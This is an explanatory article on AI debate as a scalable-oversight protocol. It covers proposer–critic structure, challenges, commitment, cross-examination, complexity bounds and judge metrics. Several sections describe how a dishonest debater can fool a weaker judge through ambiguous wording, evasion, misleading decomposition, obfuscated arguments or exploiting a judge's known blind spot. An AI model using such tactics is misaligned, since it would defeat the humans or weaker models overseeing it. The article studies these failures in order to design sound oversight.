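# Which steps of an AI debate must be guaranteed for its verdicts to be reliable

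## How an AI debate is run, and what it means for a step to be necessary

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue over a question before a less capable judge, human or machine, who decides which of them is right. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people, or weaker models they trust, to supervise systems whose work they can no longer check unaided. Researchers hope that a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone can still recognise a mistake once an opponent has pointed it out.

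Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the first version in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about what an idealised debate can decide. They also rested the proposal on the claim, which they regarded as empirical, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

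In most later protocols, one debater, the proposer, gives an answer, and the other, the critic, assesses or attacks it. Protocols differ in what else they provide, such as a reply to the critic, a way of questioning the other side, or evidence that the judge can inspect. Each of these steps uses computing time or the judge's attention, so designers have good reason to leave some out, but it is hard to know which ones the verdict depends on.

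### One debate, from question to verdict

In 2019 a team at OpenAI ran debates between people who stood in for AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give one of the team's physics questions in *Writeup*. An ice cube with a large air bubble in it is floating in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

It stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, as the University of Illinois Physics Van's *Floating Ice* explains for ordinary ice cubes, and the melted ice is exactly that weight of water, so it fills the space that the cube had taken up. The bubble makes no difference, because air weighs next to nothing and ends up in the room. Take 90 grams of ice around a bubble of 10 cubic centimetres. Afloat, it displaces 90 cubic centimetres of water. Melted, it is 90 cubic centimetres of water. (The water also cools and shrinks a little,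 which the puzzle ignores.)

Suppose the proposer nevertheless answers that the level rises. Its opening argument has three claims: the air escapes as the ice melts, the ice then sinks lower and displaces more water, and so the level rises. In debates run by Barnes and colleagues, almost the same argument, about an iceberg in a tub, fooled people.

In its critique, the critic argues that the level stays the same because the cube displaced its own weight in water all along and the escaping air took no weight with it.

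The critic then cross-examines a copy of the proposer that has not seen the critique, asking whether "displaces more water" refers to the ice alone or to the ice together with its air. If the bubble sits below the waterline, 80 cubic centimetres of ice and 10 of air are under water at first. Once the bubble opens and water fills the hole, 90 cubic centimetres of ice are under water. The ice alone now displaces more than before, but the total for ice and air stays at 90. A proposer that could switch between the two meanings could defend each claim separately. Here the copy answers "the ice alone", and the critic can quote that.

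In its rebuttal, a further speech that answers the critique, the proposer correctly insists that the ice sinks lower. The critic then makes a challenge, singling out the claim that the level must rise if the ice alone displaces more. The verdict now depends only on that claim, so the judge doesn't need to assess buoyancy in general. It compares 90 with 90 and finds for the critic.

The protocol could also have let the judge question the debaters, or given it a glass, some water and a suitable ice cube to test with. Judge access is what the judge may read, check or test without relying on the debaters' word.

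The actual 2019 rules were more elaborate. Both debaters wrote at the same time, within a 250-character limit, and then raised objections to each other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or contest it, and a contested objection could become the subject of a new round, down to a fixed depth.

### What a debate is compared with

A judge who reaches the right verdict after a debate might have reached it without the debate. Experimenters therefore run the same questions through protocols that have no critic. The usual one is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline in 2023, in a form that let the weaker judge ask the consultant questions.

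Every comparison between debate and consultancy is affected by how the consultant gets its answer. In some experiments, the experimenters assign the answer, and half the time the judge hears a skilled defence of a wrong one. In open consultancy, the model argues for whatever answer it came up with itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer the open form because assigned positions can make consultancy look artificially bad. Debate therefore passes an easier test if it beats only the assigned form.

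In answer-only judging, the judge sees only the question and the proposer's solution. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) labels each format by the speeches the judge reads. *A* is the solution alone, *AB* is the solution and a critique, and *ABA* is the solution, a critique and a rebuttal.

In machine learning, "debate" can also mean a procedure in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues rightly distinguish this from debate before a judge. In the group discussion, the participants decide the answer themselves, and no weaker party has to be protected from being misled. Findings about how many rounds such a discussion needs are therefore of little use for working out which steps a judge needs.

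Debaters can have two kinds of advantage over their judge. With an information gap, they have evidence that the judge cannot see. In many early experiments, the debaters could read a story, and the judge, who could not, had to answer questions about it from the passages they quoted. With a capability gap, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters are better at working with it. The ice cube question involves a capability gap, since the judge can see the whole question and lacks only the physics. A question about how much water is in a glass that only the debaters can see would involve an information gap.

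The distinction affects how widely a result applies. A critic who quotes a hidden passage may help by supplying evidence, but that help disappears once the judge can read the passage. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the positive findings on debate come from settings in which the experimenters withheld the reference material from the judge. Debate also requires some evidence to be open to inspection. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters who can argue forever about whether a coin landed heads or tails because nobody ever reveals the result.

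### Guaranteed, waived and removed steps

A step is guaranteed if the protocol always makes it available, whether or not anyone uses it. A debater waives a step by choosing not to take it when it is available, while a designer removes a step by leaving it out of the rules. A debate with a waived challenge and one whose protocol has no challenges may produce identical transcripts. But the debaters faced different incentives, so the verdicts may deserve different amounts of trust.

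It also matters that the debaters, not the judge, decide whether to waive a step. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate ends when a debater resigns, believing that no further statement would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels ready to decide. After the first two statements, a judge who didn't know about the passport problem might have thought Bali was obviously right. If the judge could stop the debate there, Alice would lose her reply without having waived it, which for her would have the same effect as removing the step.

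*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a protocol from the theoretical literature that relies on waivers throughout. One debater works through a long computation step by step while the other watches and may abort at any step it believes is wrong. If the second debater aborts, the judge checks only the disputed step. If it never aborts, the judge adopts the first debater's final output without checking any of it, which would be reckless if the second debater could not abort.

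The option to challenge can affect a debate even if no one uses it, as a small calculation shows. In the ice cube example, suppose the judge has a poor feel for buoyancy. Without a challenge, it accepts "the level rises" 80% of the time and the true answer, "it stays the same", only 70% of the time. If the critic makes a challenge, the judge only has to assess one narrow claim, and it gets that right 90% of the time.

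Without challenges, a proposer trained to win says the level rises, because that false answer wins 80% of the time and the true one wins 70%. Suppose the critic is allowed to challenge. Against the false answer, challenging raises the critic's chance of winning from 20% to 90%, so it challenges, and the proposer's chance falls to 10%. Against the true answer, challenging would lower the critic's chance from 30% to 10%, so it keeps quiet, and the proposer's chance stays at 70%. The proposer therefore tells the truth in every debate, and the critic never challenges. Someone reading the transcripts would see a rule that no one has used and might well delete it, and the next proposer trained to win would go back to saying that the level rises.

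The threat of a challenge changes which answer the proposer gives, but the judge in this example still rejects the true answer three times in ten. The threat works only on a proposer that has learned what the critic would do, normally by training against one. Irving and colleagues rely on the same mechanism for the debate as a whole. They write that once training is over, the debaters' opening answers are enough, and nobody needs to run the debate.

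### Two tests of necessity

Whether a protocol "needs" a step can mean two things, and the theoretical and experimental halves of the literature mostly mean different ones.

The worst-case test of whether a step is necessary is whether a dishonest debater can win without it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) states two properties that make this test precise. Completeness requires that if the original claim is correct, the debater defending it can always win by arguing honestly, whatever the opponent does. Soundness requires that if the claim is incorrect, the honest opponent can win with overwhelming probability, whatever the defender does. A step is necessary in this sense if the protocol has both properties with the step and loses at least one without it. To show this, it is enough to find one question on which a dishonest strategy succeeds without the step,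 however rarely that question comes up.

Some theorems give only an average-case guarantee, which allows failures on a small fraction of questions as long as debaters who maximise their expected win rate are honest on the rest. Li and colleagues stress the difference because their own protocol's guarantee holds for each question.

The ablation test measures whether the judge's accuracy falls when the step is dropped. Experimenters give the same questions to the same debaters and judge, once with the step and once without it, and compare the verdicts with known correct answers. Elasky and colleagues did this for rebuttals by showing the judge only the opening speeches in one condition and the full debate in the other.

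When the step being tested is the debate itself, we also need to know the judge's accuracy before the debate. In one configuration in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), accuracy with GPT-5.2 as judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, so most of the final accuracy was there before the debate. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although a drop of that size could still be chance (p = .068).

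A step can be necessary under the worst-case test even if removing it in an ablation doesn't change accuracy. One reason is deterrence. If the experimenters remove the challenge in the ice-cube example but keep the proposer that trained under it, the proposer still tells the truth and accuracy stays the same. Another reason is that the debaters in the experiment may not be trying to deceive anyone. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the debaters argued for positions they had chosen themselves, which suits a study of how to label answers but is little guide to how a model would behave if it were trying to win with a false answer. A third reason is that the failures may be rare. If removing a step opens a loophole on 5 questions in every 1,000, a random sample of 120 questions, the size of one of Elasky and colleagues' test sets, will more likely than not contain none of them. A proposer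 trained over many thousands of debates still has an incentive to find the loophole and steer debates towards it.

Conversely, a step that no theorem requires may still raise accuracy. Proofs usually assume that the judge is reliable on small enough questions and that the honest debater plays its prescribed strategy without slips, so a second explanation of the same point adds nothing. But real judges misread things, and real critics can miss a flaw on first reading and see it on the second. An ablation can justify keeping such a step, but it gives much weaker grounds for deleting one unless the debaters in the experiment had both the skill and the motive to exploit its absence.

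### Measuring the judge

An ablation is also only as reliable as its measure of the judge's performance. In proposer-critic debate, the judge either accepts an answer as correct or rejects it as incorrect. Kenton and colleagues count a true positive (TP) when the judge accepts a correct answer, a true negative (TN) when it rejects an incorrect one, a false positive (FP) when it accepts an incorrect one, and a false negative (FN) when it rejects a correct one.

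Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and two judges assess them. The first judge accepts every answer, which gives 80 true positives and 20 false positives. The second does some checking. It accepts 64 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones, which gives 64 true positives, 16 false negatives, 14 true negatives and 6 false positives.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. The agreeing judge scores 80% and the checking judge scores (64 + 14) / 100, or 78%. The agreeing judge is therefore more accurate, even though it never reads anything.

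The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. It is 100% (20/20) for the agreeing judge and 30% (6/20) for the other. Elasky and colleagues consider false positives worse than false negatives when verdicts are used as training rewards, because a false positive trains the model to treat flawed reasoning as acceptable, while a false negative only withholds a reward from a good answer.

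Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, so the two kinds get equal weight however many there are of each. The F1 score for correct answers is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is high only if the judge accepts most of the correct answers and rarely accepts an incorrect one. The score for incorrect answers uses TN in place of TP. The agreeing judge scores 0.89 on correct answers and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44, while the checking judge scores 0.85 and 0.56, for a macro-F1 of 0.71.

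The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) puts all four counts into one number:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{\text{accepted} \times \text{rejected} \times \text{correct} \times \text{wrong}}}$$

The four numbers under the root are how many answers the judge accepts, how many it rejects, how many are correct and how many are wrong (70, 30, 80 and 20 for the checking judge). The MCC ranges from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right, and is 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. For the checking judge, the numerator is 64 × 14 − 6 × 16 = 800 and the denominator is about 1,833, which gives 0.44. For the agreeing judge, both are zero, so the MCC is conventionally set to 0. Kenton and colleagues chose this measure partly because it is sensitive to a judge drifting towards either accepting everything or rejecting everything.

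| | Agrees with everything | Checks some answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 30% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.44 |

The example is realistic. The debaters that Elasky and colleagues tested solved between 61% and 74% of their problems when working alone, so a judge that accepted all their answers would have been right about as often. They also found that consultancy makes judges more likely to agree with the proposer, which is why they report macro-F1. In the example, if an experimenter removes the critic and the checking judge then starts agreeing with everything, accuracy rises from 78% to 80%. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that the critic does slight harm.

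## Challenging a single step of the argument

In the ice cube debate, the critic's challenge left the judge with a single claim to check. The theory of debate relies on critics to narrow the judge's task in the same way when an argument is far too long for any judge to read.

### Narrowing a dispute turn by turn

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with the example of counting the primes below some enormous number. The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't go through them all. The proposer states a total, then gives separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one half-total must be false too, or they won't add up to it. The critic says which half is wrong, the proposer splits that half again, and they continue until only one number is left for the judge to test.

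In a small example, the proposer says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Range in dispute | Proposer's claim for the range | Proposer's split | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

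The judge checks four small additions, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules for the critic. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute about the primes up to a trillion takes about 40 rounds. If the proposer had told the truth, every half would have been correct, and the critic would have had no error to challenge.

The full justification for the answer six is a list of all sixteen numbers with a verdict on each. The debate covers one path through that list, and the path is good evidence about the rest only because the critic chose it while looking for the false branch. If the judge had chosen each half by tossing a coin, it would have ended up at 15 one time in sixteen. Irving and colleagues compare debate with the board game Go, in which a novice can see who won a game between two strong players even if they can't judge any of the moves.

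### How many moves a question needs

To work out what debate gains from each extra move, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, such a judge can answer the questions in the complexity class P.

In a debate with one move, the proposer can give the judge a proof to check. This covers the class NP, which contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that the judge can verify quickly. For example, if a school can fit all its exams into five days without a clash, the proposer can prove it by showing a finished timetable. But if no such timetable exists, nobody knows a general way to prove that with one short message.

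With two moves, the critic can reply to the proposal. The answer is "yes" only if some proposal survives every possible reply, and the class of such questions is called Σ₂P. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, two moves are enough to find the best one, because the proposer names a destination and loses if the critic can name a better one. Two moves are too few when the reply also needs checking. In the holiday debate between Alice and Bob, Alice would win with the passport objection if Bob had no turn left to answer it. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that each additional move lets debate settle questions that fewer moves can't.

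PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long it runs. Counting primes is in PSPACE, and so is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer in a debate with polynomially many moves.

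The proof is short because it builds on a textbook result that any PSPACE question *q* can be rewritten in the form

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and *H* is a quick check that comes out true or false. This formula already describes a debate. The proposer chooses each *x* that follows a "there is", the critic chooses each *x* that follows a "for every", and *H* is the judge. The proposer can force a win exactly when the formula is true.

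Irving and colleagues call such results analogies, and they don't expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem also gives little indication of how long judging would take in practice. A polynomial-time judge may have to read the whole debate, which may take far more time than a person has.

### Writing out every step

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by how much the judge must read. It defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, counting both the question and the transcript, that the judge must be allowed to read for the honest debater to always be able to win.

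To keep that number low, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the gradual narrowing with one very long move and one very short one. The proposer writes down every step of a computation. The critic either accepts it or points to one step as faulty, and the judge checks only that step. They call this cross-examination, but it is a challenge in the sense used here, because neither debater questions the other.

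In *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (2012), one debater could already claim an error between two successive states of the other's computation and mark where to look. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies this kind of challenge to work that depends on human judgement, such as drafting a contract, so that a human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract was.

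The 2026 version represents the computation as a circuit of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. Suppose an airline requires a ticket, on paper or on a phone, and an identity document, either a passport or an identity card that the destination accepts. A passenger has a ticket on her phone and an identity card that the destination accepts, but no passport. The rules allow her to board, but the proposer argues that they don't, so it needs the circuit to output 0.

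| Gate | Rule | True value | Proposer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | has identity card AND destination accepts it | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | gate 1 OR has passport | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | paper ticket OR phone ticket | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (output) | gate 2 AND gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four written values are wrong, but only the step at gate 1 is faulty. Gate 2 follows correctly from the wrong value at gate 1, and gate 4 from the value at gate 2. The critic therefore points to gate 1. The judge reads the written 0 and the gate's two inputs, both 1. Since 1 AND 1 is 1, the step is faulty, and the judge rules that the passenger may board. If the critic had pointed to gate 2, it would have lost, because the judge only checks whether a gate's value follows from its inputs as written in the transcript.

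The bound on the judge's reading comes from adding up what it looked at. To name one gate among *s*, the critic needs log₂ *s* bits. The judge reads those, then one bit for the gate's written value and two for its inputs:

$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2 s + 3$$

The boarding circuit has four gates, so the judge reads 2 + 3 = 5 bits. This is no less than reading the five facts about the passenger directly. But doubling the number of gates adds only one bit. With 1,024 (2¹⁰) gates, the judge reads 10 + 3 = 13 bits, and with about a million, 23.

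These few bits always lead to the right verdict. If the true output is 0, an honest proposer writes every value correctly, and the judge finds nothing wrong wherever the critic points. The critic can therefore accept by pointing to any correct gate and needs no separate signal. If the true output is 1 and the proposer writes 0 at the end, the value of at least one gate must not follow from its inputs, because a transcript without a faulty gate would be the true computation. The proposer could instead write an entirely honest computation ending in 1, which would leave the critic no fault to point to. To stop the proposer from winning this way, Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a rule that the critic wins if it points to the output gate and the value there is 1.

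Without the challenge, a judge who read only the output would see a 0 every time, because the proposer's goal is to show it a 0. If the judge instead checked one of the 1,024 gates at random, it would find a single faulty gate about 0.1% of the time.

The debaters could also work through the same circuit turn by turn. The proposer, who says the output is 0, points to gate 2 as the input that makes the output 0. The critic points to gate 1 as the input that makes gate 2 a 1. The proposer then has to pick a fact that makes gate 1 a 0, but whichever fact it picks, the judge checks it and finds a 1. The judge has read three pointers and one fact, or 4 bits. In general, the judge reads one bit more than the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on its longest path, so this method suits shallow circuits. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge would read 1,001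 bits, compared with 23 when the critic points straight to the fault.

#### Why the proposer has to commit first

The challenge works only if the proposer can't change its transcript afterwards. Otherwise, when the critic pointed to gate 1, the proposer could correct that value to 1 and leave gate 2 at 0, moving the fault to a gate the critic hadn't named.

A small experiment by Irving and colleagues with images of handwritten digits shows how much commitment can matter. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the two debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the true digit and the other tried to get the judge to pick a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. The honest debater won 88.9% of debates when the liar had to name its digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong digit. With four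 pixels, the figures were 48.2%, 85.2% and 59.7%. Part of the difference may come from the number of options, because the judge chose between two digits instead of ten when the liar had to commit. The debaters chose their pixels by searching through possible continuations with full access to the judge, so these figures describe strong play rather than the performance of trained debaters.

A critic also has to commit to where the argument first goes wrong. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the critic claims that a particular lemma contains the *first* mistake. The proposer replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The critic can't then dispute the earlier theorem, because it has already said that everything before the lemma is sound. Without the word "first", it could keep shifting its objection from one statement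 to another until the debate ended.

#### Challenging the judge's own work

The debaters can apply the same method to the judge's work. Suppose a debate of the 2018 kind ends with a long transcript and a long procedure for checking it. The proposer also writes out every step of that procedure, and the critic points to a faulty one. The judge then has to verify only that step instead of carrying out the whole procedure.

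Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this device to prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. That class is PSPACE with a fixed advice string, of polynomial length, supplied for each question length. In theory, then, limiting the judge to one small check doesn't reduce the range of questions that debate can settle.

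The judge can't read many fewer than log *n* bits. If it reads ℓ bits, choosing each place according to what it has read so far, it can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. When the answer depends on every bit of the question, those places must include all *n* bits of it. Demirci and Say (2012), in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, cite an older theorem that a judge who tosses a modest number of coins can decide PSPACE questions by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. This is consistent with the log *n* limit because Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count the bits the judge reads from the question.

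The paper concludes that for a question a million bits long, the judge needs to read only around 20 bits, however complex the problem is. That conclusion is too strong, because the paper's upper bound depends on the size of the circuit. If the circuit has *n*² gates, a million-bit question needs a trillion of them, and the bound is 43 bits. This is still very little to read, but the bound grows with the difficulty of the problem.

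### Deleting a round that the judge never reads

In the debate over 1,024 gates, the judge reads at most three of the values that the proposer writes, so a designer might want to leave most of them out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a lemma about rounds in which the judge never reads either debater's message, whatever the question and whatever the debaters write. The designer can delete such a round without changing the judge, and the honest debater will still be able to force a win.

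This needs a proof because the debaters read and adapt to messages that the judge never reads. Suppose the proposer writes a 0 or a 1 in round 3, and the honest critic's winning strategy is to give one reply in round 4 after a 0 and another after a 1. If the designer deletes round 3, the critic no longer knows which reply to give.

The critic can solve this by imagining that the proposer wrote a 0 and carrying on from there. Its strategy wins against every opponent, including one that actually wrote a 0, and the judge never looks at the place where the two debates would differ. A dishonest proposer gains nothing, because it could have made the same moves from round 4 onwards after writing a 0. An honest proposer can fill in the critic's missing message in the same way. A designer can repeat the deletion to cut any debate in which the judge reads ℓ bits down to at most 2^ℓ rounds.

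The condition that the judge *never* reads the round must hold in every debate that could take place, not only in the debates that did. In the boarding example, the critic pointed to gate 1, and the judge didn't look at gate 3. Suppose a designer sees a hundred such transcripts and stops requiring the proposer to write the value of gate 3. The next proposer can write gates 1 and 2 truthfully and still give the false output 0. When the critic points to the output gate, the judge needs the value of gate 3 to check it and finds none. If the judge gives the proposer the benefit of the doubt, the false answer wins.

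So a designer can't use the lemma to justify deleting a round that the judge would read only if a dispute arose. In any one run of the 1,024-gate debate, the judge reads almost none of the values, but the critic must be able to send the judge to any of them.

Even when the lemma allows deleting a round, it assumes an honest strategy that wins against every opponent. A trained debater might win only most of its debates, and partly by picking up hints from what its opponent writes, including messages the judge never sees. Deleting the round could hurt such a debater by removing some of those hints.

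### What the guarantee assumes

These results depend on optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power, an agreed rule for combining steps, and a judge who checks the chosen step correctly. Irving and colleagues acknowledged the gap between these conditions and practice, writing that their theory treats judges as "limited but free of error".

#### Optimal play

If a critic finds the faulty gate in only 60% of false computations, a false answer wins in the other 40%. Irving and colleagues describe how even a good critic could get worse. If both debaters learn to be honest, the critic may forget how to point out lies because it no longer sees any. A debater that goes back to lying would then win for a while.

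In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory mostly analyses a game whose judge the debaters already know, and that the existence of a winning strategy doesn't mean training will find it. In their model, the debaters don't initially know how the judge decides and have to learn it from the verdicts. They construct cases in which debaters who play against each other can't learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a constant number of mistakes. These cases don't undermine the theorem about optimal play, but they show that we can't infer from it whether training will produce such play.

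#### Unlimited computing power

When the proposer has written out the whole computation, the critic only needs to check the gates one by one, which takes about as much work as running the circuit. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a result of this kind in which the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

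The PSPACE theorem requires much more of the debaters. For example, a proposer defending the correct number of primes below an enormous number has to know that count, and the best known methods for computing it take exponential time. Debaters with limited computing power also face obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither side can feasibly locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses these arguments by adding conditions, including that a claim must not depend on a small set of evidence.

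#### An agreed rule for combining steps

In a circuit, everyone knows how each gate depends on its inputs, so a single faulty step is enough to discredit the transcript. In ordinary arguments, it is often unclear how the conclusion depends on each step. Suppose the proposer cites 99 papers and the critic shows that one of them is flawed. The proposer can answer that its conclusion never depended on that paper, and the judge then has to assess the whole literature, which the challenge was supposed to make unnecessary.

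Li and colleagues therefore have the parties agree at the start on a simple rule, for example that a claim is true if most of the published papers support it. Suppose the proposer claims that two thirds do. If the conclusion is false, at most half do, so the proposer must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks at random among the papers cited in support will hit a lie with probability at least (1/6) / (2/3), or one in four, and will probably find one within a few attempts.

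But if the proposer claims that 50 papers out of 99 support the conclusion, one false entry is enough to overturn the majority, and a random pick has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. For this case, the protocol also lets the critic object that the conclusion is too sensitive to individual papers, and the proposer loses if the critic demonstrates this. This rule seems reasonable when the individual judgements are fuzzy, although it also rules out true conclusions that depend on one piece of evidence.

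Random processes cause a different problem. Irving and colleagues point out that in a simulation with chance events, a dishonest proposer could choose the outcomes so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. For example, if it reports 100 heads in a row from a fair coin, no individual toss is suspicious, so the critic has no single step to challenge. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, both debaters contribute to each random number, so neither can choose the outcome.

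The same protocol allows for steps on which people disagree. In one example, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the proposer excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If the critic disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to three quarters. Over 1,000 steps, errors of one part in 1,000 in these estimates could add up to a completely different conclusion, so the theorem requires that the final answer not be too sensitive to them.

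#### A judge who checks the step correctly

A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether its verdicts are reliable, because a debater chooses what the judge has to check. Suppose the judge evaluates 1,023 of the 1,024 gates correctly and is always wrong about the remaining one, so its accuracy across gates is 99.9%. A dishonest critic who knows about the weakness can challenge that gate in every debate and defeat an honest proposer each time.

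The judge's mistakes also do disproportionate harm during training. Lechner and colleagues consider problems on which the best learner would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gets *k* rounds wrong, some of these problems force every learner to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner eventually sees the correct labels apart from *k* corrupted ones, the corresponding guarantee is only *k* mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. This is because a debater sees only a verdict on its argument, never the true answer.

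Repetition can help if the judge misses errors through bad luck rather than a fixed weakness. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) studies a judge with a small, fixed memory. The proposer reports what several pointers read in the question, and the judge secretly follows one of them. If the proposer lies about a different pointer, the judge doesn't notice, and the lie could keep the simulation going forever. The judge would then never get to try again with another pointer.

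Gezer's remedy is to let the critic concede the round if the judge hasn't noticed the lie. The judge then makes a new secret choice for the next round. If the judge has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie in each round, the chance that it misses every lie over 17 rounds is below 1%. The critic never needs to concede against an honest proposer, but without this option a dishonest proposer could keep the judge stuck in the first round.

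## Questioning the other debater

In a debate over a circuit, the proposer commits itself by writing down the value of every gate. In ordinary language, a proposer can state all its claims without making clear what it has committed to, because its words can have more than one meaning. The OpenAI team that ran debates between people in 2019 met this problem as soon as it tried to narrow a debate to one claim.

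### Why free-text debates failed

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

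At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the crowdworkers who judged the debates tended to rush. The team then switched to smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

Honest debaters couldn't make their opponents answer questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to know what "varying" meant and asked a question in return. Judges lost track of which questions the debaters had answered, and both sides often repeated their strongest point in slightly different words. Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true statements about the parts.

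### The rules that replaced free text

The team responded with a structured format:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time. The argument, including the claim it supports, can have at most 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections at the same time, again within 250 characters. They can object to particular claims or to the way the other side's argument fits together.
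3. Each debater concedes or contests every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of a new round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
5. Each new round lowers a depth limit by one. When the limit reaches zero, or no contested objections remain, the judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

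Because both debaters write at the same time, neither gains by going first or last. The rules didn't specify who picks the contested objection in step 4, so the team made the test harder by letting the dishonest debater pick. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that if a random debater picks each time, the dishonest one can return to the same question whenever it gets to pick, and the debate may never reach a claim that the judge can assess. Under their later rules, a debater has to give up a little of its score to choose where the debate goes next.

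The structured format made evasion harder but still allowed ambiguity. In an example based on one from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this with two claims, that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest debater attacks the second claim, the dishonest debater says that "between" includes 5. If the honest debater instead objects that 5 is counted twice, the dishonest debater says that "between" excludes 5.

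An honest debater can clear up one ambiguous word by asking about it, but physics debates contain many. "The displacement due to the iceberg" can refer to the ice with or without its air, to the volume under water or the weight, and to displaced air as well as displaced water. Explaining these distinctions takes more than 250 characters. The judge can't simply rule against a debater for being ambiguous, because honest debaters are sometimes ambiguous too.

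### Questioning a copy from earlier in the debate

The team's remedy was cross-examination. Instead of making an argument, a debater can ask a question of up to 200 characters about an earlier claim, objection or answer. A copy of the debater that wrote the earlier statement, restored to its state just after writing it, replies in up to 200 characters. The copy doesn't know which claim the debate later focused on. The questioner can ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which exchange to quote to the judge.

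In the debate about primes, the honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. If the copy says "greater than 5 and at most 10", the honest debater attacks the claim that this range contains two primes. If the copy includes 5, the honest debater attacks the way the claims add up.

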